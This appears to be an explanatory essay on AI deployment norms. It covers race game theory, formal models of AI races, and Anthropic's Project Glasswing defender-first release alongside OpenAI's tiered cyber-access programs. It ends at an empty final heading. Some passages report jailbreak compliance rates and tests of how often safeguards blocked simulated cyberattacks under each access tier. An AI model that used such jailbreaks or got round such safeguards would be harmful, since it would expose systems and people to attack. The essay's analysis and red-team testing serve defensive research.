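# Deployment norms that put security and democratic strength ahead of scale

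## What it would mean to compete on secure deployment

Deployment norms are shared expectations about when, to whom and under what conditions an AI developer makes a model available for use. They matter because the companies that build the most capable models, and the American and Chinese governments behind them, compete mainly on how capable those models are and how fast they spread. Some researchers, executives and campaigners want developers and countries to compete instead on how securely they deploy AI. Whether such competition is possible depends on what makes a country stronger and on whether careful developers can survive competition from careless ones.

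### Models, weights and releases

An AI model is a program whose behavior comes mostly from numbers that a computer adjusts during training, rather than from rules that engineers write. Those numbers are the model's weights, and whoever holds them can run the model and alter it. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. Training one takes enormous numbers of specialized chips, but copying its weights is little harder than copying any other large file.

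Deployment means putting a model to use. It is internal when the company's own staff use the model, for instance to help build the next one, and external when outsiders do. A developer can serve outside users from its own computers and keep the weights private, which lets it watch for abuse, tighten the rules or switch the model off. It can instead publish the weights for anyone to download, which is called an open-weight release and cannot be undone. Other arrangements fall between these two. In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps, with a check at each step. Defender-first access means that the people who protect software and infrastructure get the model before the public does. All these choices affect proliferation, the spread of a capability to more actors, which can also happen through theft, copying or a rival's independent work.

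Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that a developer uses to try to stop harmful use of a model. They often fail, and prompting methods that get past them are called jailbreaks. In pre-release evaluation, testers probe a model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards before outsiders can use it, partly to find such weaknesses. The US government's testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. They found that R1-0528, a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models in the comparison. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, cites these figures in its policy paper *2028* (2026).

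A deployment is secure if misuse, theft and unintended harm stay within stated limits that others can check. Checking is the hard part, since a developer's own assurance that its model is safe gives a customer or a rival government very little evidence. Secure deployment would replace the habit of racing to scale, in which developers build larger models and win users sooner, doing less security work as a result.

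### When a practice becomes a norm

Testing models before release is only a practice when a single company does it. It becomes a norm once developers expect it of each other, outsiders can see who has complied, and those who don't comply face consequences. The law can impose these consequences, but they can also take the form of lost contracts or staff departures.

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia, for example, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control: internal controls on a model's capabilities and behavior, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. So the shared expectation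 exists on paper. Visibility is weaker because the auditors report to the company's own board, and the public presumably hears what the company chooses to pass on.

The pact has no penalties and sets no limit on how fast anyone develops AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines this gap with an economic model. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Trump called the pact "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it and told reporters that it was only "a start".

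### The lesson of social media

In a television interview summarized by GZERO Media (2025), Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, an American group that campaigns on the social effects of technology, said "We beat China to social media" but that this had made the United States "radically weaker". He argued that the real contest is over "who's better at applying and governing" a technology.

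This reasoning comes from Harris's talk *The Narrow Path* (2025). Social media companies earned money from attention, so they built products to hold it, and the societies that adopted those products became more addicted, divided and distracted. The technology didn't require this, and companies with other incentives would have designed it differently. Harris sees the same pattern in AI, with American firms chasing general intelligence while China applies AI in factories and medicine. A country could lead in AI capability and still end up worse off if it spreads poorly safeguarded products among its own citizens.

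This works as an argument that being first and being stronger are different things, but it has gaps as evidence about AI. Researchers still dispute how much of the decline in young people's mental health was caused by social media. Harris also compares America with an America that had better social media. The relevant comparison for a race is with an America that came second, and that might have spent the decade using a Chinese company's products with the same incentives. A lead in AI might also help a country break into a rival's power grid, which a lead in social media could not.

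### Resilience as an advantage

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Brian Jackson (2026), writing for RAND, an American policy research organization, puts a similar intuition in economic terms. The pentathlon consists of five races that other analysts had already identified: developing the most advanced AI, adopting it across the economy, dominating the world market for it, turning it into military power, and avoiding a race to the bottom on safety. Jackson expects accidents throughout. He borrows the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of a normal accident, which results from a system's complexity and tight coupling however good its safety devices are, and argues that autonomous AI agents inside already complex systems will routinely produce such accidents.

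If so, reaching advanced AI first is a sprint, followed by a marathon in which each country accumulates benefits and incident costs year after year. Success depends on the net benefit. Jackson sketches four futures, from one in which small incidents barely reduce the gains to one in which the damage far exceeds them. In the two middle ones, he assumes that the runner-up in the sprint has incident costs 5 percent lower than the winner's, and finds that this is enough for the runner-up to overtake the winner eventually.

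How soon the runner-up overtakes the winner depends heavily on the size of the incident costs. In an invented example, AI brings each country benefits worth 100 a year, incidents cost the winner 95 a year, and the runner-up starts two years later with incident costs 5 percent lower. The winner nets 5 a year and the runner-up 9.75, so the runner-up's total passes the winner's a little over four years after the winner began. If incidents cost the winner only 50 a year, the runner-up takes 42 years to pass it. If they cost 103, the winner loses 3 a year indefinitely while the runner-up gains about 2.

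Jackson concedes that the incidents he knew of in July 2026 did fairly little damage and mostly hurt whoever caused them, which puts the world nearer the 42-year case. Infosecurity Magazine also describes later disclosures that models under test had got into other companies' systems, and those incidents fit that description less well. Resilience looks more like insurance against bad futures than a sure way to win. The argument also holds only if the runner-up gets the technology at all and the winner cannot use its head start to prevent this. Still, there is room to compete on resilience, since Jackson finds that neither the American AI Action Plan nor China's current five-year plan treats managing AI risk in general as a source of national advantage.

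### Democratic strength, and a conflict with security

Democratic strength is a society's capacity to keep power dispersed and accountable, protect civil liberties and decide publicly how it will use AI. It differs from resilience, since a dictatorship could be very resilient. Secure deployment often supports democratic strength, because voters who cannot tell real recordings from fakes will struggle to hold anyone to account, but the two goals can also conflict.

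If a model is very good at finding flaws in software, the secure course is to give it only to a few dozen vetted organizations, because criminals could use it too. The developer, or a government pressuring the developer, then decides which hospitals, newspapers and foreign allies get to repair their systems first, and those left out cannot examine the model to judge whether the danger justifies the restriction. Publishing the weights removes that problem but gives criminals the model. Harris calls the two directions "Lock It Down" and "Let It Rip", and expects dystopia from the first and chaos from the second. His narrow path between them, on which responsibility matches power at every level, is more a goal than a rule, though he attaches a few modest steps to it, such as product liability and protection for whistleblowers.

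It also matters who writes the rules, because a deployment norm could keep every model secure and still leave a handful of executives in charge. When Amodei proposed in September 2026 that the industry slow down, Karpf (2026) agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that unregulated commercial racing is likely to lead to bad outcomes, but objected to letting the competing companies decide the remedy. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning at the time and preparing to sell its shares to the public.

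### The view that speed is security

Many people think the greater danger lies in slowing down, because a democracy that does so may lose the lead that protects it. Anthropic argued this at length in May 2026. The company would profit from several of the policies it recommends, but its argument deserves an answer on its merits.

Authoritarian governments have always needed people to watch and arrest others, which has limited how much they can repress. Powerful AI may remove that limit. In war, a government with a new capability in targeting or finding software flaws could field it within weeks, Anthropic estimates. If a Chinese laboratory had been first to reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first use of a system that finds and combines software vulnerabilities by itself. Leads also compound,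 because developers increasingly use models to help build their successors, so a country that falls behind at the wrong moment might never catch up.

The strongest step in the argument concerns safety. With Chinese rivals close behind, American companies feel more pressure to release models without proper precautions, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of losing ground. A rival that overtook them might be less careful. By Anthropic's count, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. The company thinks tighter chip controls and action against copying could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. On this reasoning, that lead would give democracies the time they need to be careful.

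"Whoever wins AI wins", President Trump said in September 2026, according to Reuters, as cited in Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026). In an interview with ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, Amodei called the argument that China would jump ahead of a slower America "absolutely correct". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for slower gains in capability, but only if the slowdown does not let China overtake the United States and its allies, as The Indian Express explains in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

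Critics challenge the link between a lead and safety. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which Leonard Dung conceived, disputes that the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks) would gain a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. It argues that racing would raise the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability. On this view, fear of a dominant adversary is as good a reason to seek an agreement as to race. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop, but asks what the lead is supposed to be in, by how much and for how long. Bauschard also asks how a marginal advantage in a model becomes military domination when factories, energy and alliances also count.

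Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in chip controls and by large-scale distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If a lead can be lost this way, releasing a model quickly with weak protection gives part of that lead away. Anyone who wants democracies to stay ahead should therefore want the weights guarded and the copying stopped. The remaining disagreement is over how much time to allow for testing and staged access.

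Evidence could help settle part of this disagreement. The case for speed is stronger if a lead of a few months produces a military or economic advantage that later adopters cannot recover, if developers that hold a model back lose their position permanently, or if Chinese developers ignore restraint even when they can verify it. The case for secure deployment is stronger if followers catch up within months whatever the leader does, if losses from incidents approach the benefits of deployment, if buyers start choosing suppliers by their security record, or if rivals respond to restraint by showing restraint too. Both sides can cite Anthropic's estimate that American models were at least several months ahead, because a lead that short is easy to lose by waiting but also hard to describe as lasting protection.

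### A game with two developers

Much of the disagreement is about incentives, which a small table can show. Two developers each choose to deploy securely or fast, without seeing the other's choice. Deploying fast means skipping security work to ship sooner. The numbers are in arbitrary units, and higher is better.

| | Rival is secure | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is secure** | 6 (rival gets 6) | 1 (rival gets 8) |
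| **Developer is fast** | 8 (rival gets 1) | 3 (rival gets 3) |

If its rival is secure, a developer gets 8 by going fast and 6 by being secure. If its rival is fast, it gets 3 by going fast and 1 by being secure. Going fast is better by 2 either way, so both developers go fast and get 3 each, although they would get 6 each if both were secure. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't help, because a developer that fully believes its rival will be secure still does better by going fast.

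Now charge a penalty *p* for going fast. Secure is better against a secure rival if 6 > 8 − *p*, and better against a fast rival if 1 > 3 − *p*. Both conditions come to *p* > 2. Above that level secure is the better choice whatever the rival does, and nobody has to trust anybody. Below it, nothing changes at all. (A developer that expects to escape detection some of the time will discount the penalty, so the actual fine has to be larger.)

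Suppose instead that there is no penalty, but the lone racer gets 5 rather than 8, perhaps because customers avoid a supplier with a record of break-ins, or because a disaster that follows from a careless release would ruin the racer too. Against a secure rival, a developer gets 6 by deploying securely and 5 by deploying fast. Against a fast rival, it gets 1 by deploying securely and 3 by deploying fast. Each developer wants to match the other, so both-secure and both-fast are both stable, and assurance about the rival is enough to move them from both-fast to both-secure. If *q* is the probability that the rival is secure, deploying securely is worth 6*q* + (1 − *q*) and deploying fast is worth 5*q* + 3(1 − *q*), so deploying securely is better when *q* exceeds two-thirds. Even a weak penalty helps in this version, since a penalty of 1 lowers the required confidence to one-third.

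People disagree about which version describes real developers. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects the first version in its title and invites readers to enter their own probability of doom. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) derives both versions from one model. When the risk of disaster is low relative to the profit from continuing, a firm keeps developing regardless of what its rival does. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. The paper quotes Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who both said in January 2026 that they would favor a pause if every competitor paused as well. Their statements fit the second version but don't commit them to pausing.

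Assurance is fragile in their model. If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, racing forever can become self-enforcing. If firms have little trust in each other's rationality, every outcome is a race that ends in disaster. With moderate trust, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Amodei's plan would first embed outside evaluators permanently inside each company, then seek coordination among companies in democracies, and then with the rest of the world. The evaluators could provide assurance among companies that let them in, but not about a Chinese rival that keeps them out.

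### Formal models of AI races

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents an early model with more developers and finer choices. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everybody, and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster. The larger *μ* is, the more the race depends on capability rather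 than on skipping precautions.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own. This equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

- If no team knows any capability, even its own, all choose *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or full safety once *μ* reaches *en*. Trimming safety a little improves a team's chance of winning, but adds risk in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway.
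- If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams gamble and strong ones are careful.
- If every team knows every capability, the leader's safety depends on its margin Δ over the second team: *s* = Δ/*e*, again up to 1. At that level the second team no longer finds it worthwhile to undercut the leader.

For *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

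| Teams | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk, and so does a larger role for skill. Adding teams raises it in the first and last columns wherever there is any risk to begin with. In the middle column the effect can reverse. With *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the probability of disaster from 56 to 72 percent when *μ* = 1, but lowers it from 3 to 1.3 percent when *μ* = 5. In the second case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

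These teams choose once and cannot react, which limits how far the finding that ignorance is safest counts against transparency, and so against norms that rely on outsiders being able to see. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. Low risk leads to racing, high risk leads to mutual pacing, and intermediate risk can lead to either. In this model, a firm that can conceal its progress until it deploys can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Visibility therefore seems to help when developers can act on what they see, but publishing a league table of capabilities might well make things worse if they have no means of responding to it.

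*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a June 2026 working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, models how the number of competing firms affects the race. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected payoff to a firm from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, yet the firms still race. Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, that a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. *The Suicide Region* (2025), also a formal model, similarly finds that the race stops only if developers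 bear the losses from ruin themselves, and derives how much private liability would make waiting worthwhile again.

Extra resources always bring AGI closer, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the same critical number. With few firms, extra resources lower the risk because each firm can put more into both safety and speed, while with many firms they raise it. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated industry. Dziuda describes a policy mix of fewer competitors with more support. This may be the right approach to catastrophe, but it is uncomfortable for democratic strength because a society would have to accept concentrated power in exchange for safety.

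Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are fairly hopeful about individual restraint, arguing that if one firm credibly commits to going slower, its rivals should slow down as well. Gan is less hopeful. In Gan's model, the takeoff period, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, lasts 18 months when three laboratories race and 69 months when they follow a common rule on research spending. The probability of catastrophe is 75 percent in the race and about 4 percent under the rule. When only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, the others slow part of the way, but most of the benefit depends on binding them too. If the laboratories keep racing but each raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the risk is still 54 percent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from another group's scenario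 as inputs, so they are not evidence about the real danger, and the useful result is the comparison between policies.

People may not behave like the players in these models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put human subjects in a race where they could advance safely or unsafely. Their unsafe choices depended on the state of the competition rather than on the level of risk or their own attitude to risk. The game was stylized, and executives with boards and lawyers might act differently. If the result carries over to them, warnings about danger will do little by themselves, and the developer that has just fallen behind will need the most watching.

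Gan's model leaves customers out of the laboratories' payoffs. This simplification isolates the incentive to go faster, but it also means that no laboratory in the model can win business by being more secure. Amodei's "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety, depends on that reward. In September 2026 he wrote that Anthropic had pursued this approach from the beginning, but that he had become convinced it was not enough without a slower pace.

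## Claude Mythos Preview: access for defenders first

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced its most capable model and declined to sell it to the public, an early test of whether a developer can compete on security. The general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, is unusually good at finding vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker can use) and writing exploits (programs that use them). Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes some of the flaws the model found. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw, 16 years old, was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to gain complete control of a machine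 from an ordinary user's account.

Anthropic expected other developers to reach this level soon and feared that some would release their models without adequate safeguards. It therefore started a program called Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to organizations that maintain important software so they could fix it before attackers had a comparable model.

### Who got access, and on what terms

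The named partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to scan their own systems and open-source software, the freely shared code that most other software depends on.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that the model read and $125 per million that it wrote. It also donated $4 million in cash to open-source organizations, with $2.5 million going through the Linux Foundation to two security projects and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Partners agreed to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.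 It later also let partners share their findings with regulators and open-source maintainers, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*.

On June 2, Anthropic roughly quadrupled the program's size. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new organizations in more than 15 countries, many in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which the first group had barely covered. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals would probably need such tools eventually. Later that month, the US government suspended access to the successor model, Mythos 5, so access through the program was less secure than it had appeared.

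The best-known precedent is OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, a text-generating model, in 2019. OpenAI worried about fake news, spam and impersonation, so in February it published only a version less than a tenth the size of the full model. It published larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Critics called the caution a publicity stunt, as they did again in 2026. Two researchers from Brown University published their own replica in August, before OpenAI released the full model.

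OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by model size, and anyone could download each version once it was out. Glasswing expands access by groups of users, and Anthropic keeps the weights, so it can withdraw access. The delay also had a clearer purpose in 2026 because developers could use the time to fix specific software flaws, whereas nobody could protect society against fake news in the nine months of GPT-2's staged release.

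### From 23,019 suspected flaws to 75 repairs

Anthropic published its first results on May 22, in an update to *Project Glasswing* (2026). The roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries a large part of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model.

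The figures for open-source software are more informative because Anthropic tracked the flaws from discovery to repair. It used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 projects, and the model estimated that it had found 23,019 flaws, 6,202 of which it rated high or critical. Security specialists, mostly from six independent firms, had assessed 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 (90.6 percent) to be real flaws but confirmed the high or critical rating for only 1,094 (62.4 percent), so the model often overstated the severity of what it found. If the unassessed findings resemble the assessed ones, the 6,202 include nearly 3,900 flaws that are high or critical.

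Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to the maintainers, the people who look after each project, and they had patched 75. Some of the 530 came from a batch of 1,129 reports of all severities that Anthropic had sent without human vetting, because maintainers sometimes asked for everything at once. Another 827 confirmed flaws had not yet been reported.

Finding flaws had become easier because a company can run more copies of a model, but the later steps need people. Someone has to reproduce the flaw, judge its severity, check whether a fix already exists and write a report that a busy maintainer will trust. The maintainer, often a volunteer, then has to design a repair that doesn't break anything else. High and critical flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The process is easier for companies that repair their own code. In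 three weeks, users of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, patched more than 2,100 flaws with a weaker public model.

The 75 understates progress. Most of the reports were recent, and Anthropic's policy gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. Maintainers also fix some flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to look for those repairs itself. The count also excludes flaws that partners repaired in their own products. But Anthropic acknowledged that the low number also reflected a real problem, because even its slow pace of reporting was adding to an overloaded system. The count also overstates progress in one respect, since a patch doesn't protect users until they install it.

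### What had changed by November

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of its open-source findings. Openwall (2026), a site for security specialists, recorded the repair figures the dashboard showed in May. These figures cover flaws of every severity, so they should be compared with the 97 patches out of 1,596 reports, not the 75 out of 530.

| All severities | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
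| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

The number of patches grew faster than the number of reports, so repair did speed up. But every flaw reported by May 22 had passed the 90-day mark by August 20, so it being too early no longer excused the low number of fixes. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those first 1,596 reports, which is very unlikely, maintainers would have fixed only 39 percent of them. Some of the reports were false alarms or duplicates that needed no fix, though someone still had to read them.

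Sorting out duplicates took a lot of work. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three of the totals fell in November because many reported findings were duplicates. It also defines the "true positive rate", which was 94.2 percent, to include duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. The rate therefore measures how often the model's findings are real defects, but it is a poor guide to how many useful repairs will follow.

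Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck provides the most persistent outside check. He follows Anthropic's ledger, a public list of every finding the company has reported or plans to report. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* found only 27 entries marked as fixed, and ten that Anthropic still had not disclosed after its own 90-day limit. By September the ledger showed 202 fixes, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported 217 in November. Of 7,349 entries, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn 419.

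Garrity's count of 217 fixes is hard to reconcile with the dashboard's 629. The ledger omits most details of a finding until its disclosure period ends, which might explain part of the gap. By either count, maintainers had fixed under 2 percent of what the models had flagged, and only 15 fixes had appeared in the ledger since September.

Partners seem to have become much better at finding flaws in their own systems. They reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* adds that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. The evidence is thinner than it looks because the count comes from 33 survey reports by organizations that classified their findings in different ways, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) explains.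 The verified flaws have also not necessarily been repaired. On October 8, Anthropic (2026) wrote of Glasswing that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

### OpenAI's wider door

OpenAI had started a program called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, two months before Glasswing. It addressed the same danger by verifying many users instead of choosing a few. In April, OpenAI began expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests and can analyze software without its source code. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that individuals verify their identity online, while companies apply through an OpenAI representative. OpenAI may limit the permissive models where it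 can't see how customers use them, such as when a customer has arranged for OpenAI to keep no data.

Company applicants describe their intended work, provide business details and show a government-issued identity document. OpenAI's terms then allow the company's staff to do defensive work such as vulnerability research, malware analysis and authorized testing, but forbid unauthorized break-ins, credential theft, destructive software, and sharing or selling access. A customer that breaks these rules must cover any resulting claims against OpenAI, and OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion. OpenAI doesn't expect the checks to prevent all misuse. Since September 1, individual members have also needed a hardware-backed passkey to log in, according to *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* by Yubico, which sells devices for these passkeys.

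In August OpenAI divided access into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Blue suits most defenders, while Red is for people who need to prove that an exploit works or test systems by attacking them. SecurityBrief Asia reported that in an internal OpenAI test of advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining exploits, the model in the Red tier completed 95 percent and the general model used through Blue completed 2 percent.

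Anthropic moved toward the same design. On October 6 it merged Glasswing with its own verification program and created three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out:

- Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis and checking suspected flaws. Individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
- Red Team Access adds authorized attacks on an organization's own systems and the development of exploits. Only organizations can apply, for up to 75 users, and they must have background checks and control over their staff's devices.
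- Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, with up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government. Existing Glasswing members moved into this tier.

Anthropic tested the tiers by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten simulated attacks five times each. Without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point and four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none and the model completed 34, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). The model's success rate was about the same with no safeguards. Above the first tier, then, security depends on choosing the right people, watching what they do and keeping thieves out of their accounts. Applicants attest to many of the required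 security controls themselves, so the weakest approved organization may matter more than the average one.

### Who benefits, who does the work and who decides

OpenAI, a competitor, raised a reasonable objection to Glasswing in April. Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, told CNN that AI companies should help everyone who needs protection "and not just reserve it for the Fortune 50" (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*). Most of Glasswing's named partners are among the richest companies in the world. Two partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so early access could help them against smaller rivals that had to wait.

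The reply is that a repair in Apple's or Microsoft's code protects everybody who uses it, so starting with the most widely used software protects the most people per flaw. This justifies the first choices fairly well, but it does less for a town water company whose old control software none of the partners maintains. The June expansion helped, and in August Anthropic began to offer the model's results without access to the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a customer of a security product might receive a list of suggested patches but have no way to ask for an exploit. This looks like a better answer to the problem of favoritism than giving more organizations access to the model, since it spreads the protection while letting fewer people use the dangerous ability.

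Small maintainers have the more serious complaint, because the program adds to their work. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, warned in April that existing patch cycles were not ready for what was coming, according to IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026). Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analyzed by November 6, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as low severity, Poireault reports. Many such reports can leave a project less secure if its maintainer misses a serious one among them.

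Others have had better experiences. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, found Anthropic's reports as good as those from people and sometimes better, especially when they included a working exploit. Curl and OpenSSL may simply differ in how many flaws remained to be found. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), which includes Arapov's comments, also describes a test of Anthropic's new scanning service in which 85 of 97 findings met the company's standard for disclosure and only one was invalid. The test covered only findings rated high or critical, and maintainers who opt in receive reports that no person has reviewed.

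Anthropic added $35 million in credits for open-source security in August. The credits pay for more use of Claude, which can draft patches and sort reports, but they don't cover volunteers' living costs. The $4 million in donations could, but it is 4 percent of the value of the original credits, and funding for people was what needed to increase.

Glasswing also left a private company to decide whose systems got repaired first, a concrete case of the conflict between security and democratic strength. Baker said OpenAI didn't want to be the sole judge of who gets its tools, although its terms leave the final decision to OpenAI. Anthropic suggested at the launch that an independent body, with public and private members, might eventually take over such work. Six months later, its published criteria were a real improvement on an invitation list, but Anthropic still made the final decision on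 the lower tiers, and a rejected applicant's only remedy was to apply again after seven days. The US government is the second reviewer for the top tier. That gives the decision some public authority, but a foreign electricity company may therefore depend on the US government's goodwill as well as Anthropic's.

### Whether scarcity was good marketing

Project Glasswing was good marketing. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier (2026) called it "a fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and criticized Anthropic for asking the public to trust figures without the details behind them. Schneier is a prominent security expert with no obvious reason to favor a rival laboratory.

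There is independent evidence that the ability was real. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. XBOW, a security company, found it significantly better than all existing models on a test of exploits against websites. These results don't fully rebut Schneier's claim, which was about finding flaws, because the tests mostly measure exploiting them. Anthropic conceded in May that many public models could already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones. So the case for restricting Mythos Preview is stronger if it rests on exploitation, where there is better evidence that the model was ahead.

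In place of the missing details, each ledger entry contains a hash, a digital fingerprint of the finding. When Anthropic publishes the finding, anyone can check it against the hash to confirm that the company hasn't rewritten it. The hash doesn't show that the finding was serious or new, which matters given the 1,654 duplicates. Garrity also observed that attackers were exploiting almost none of the published flaws. The flaws may have been unimportant, or defenders may have fixed them first, and the public record doesn't yet show which.

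Anthropic could have had both motives. It gave up revenue from general sales of its best model for a while, but gained publicity and close relations with large customers. If holding back a dangerous model is also good for business, that is encouraging for anyone who wants companies to compete on security. The risk is that companies learn to advertise danger. Outside testing before the announcement would make that harder.

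### How long the head start lasted

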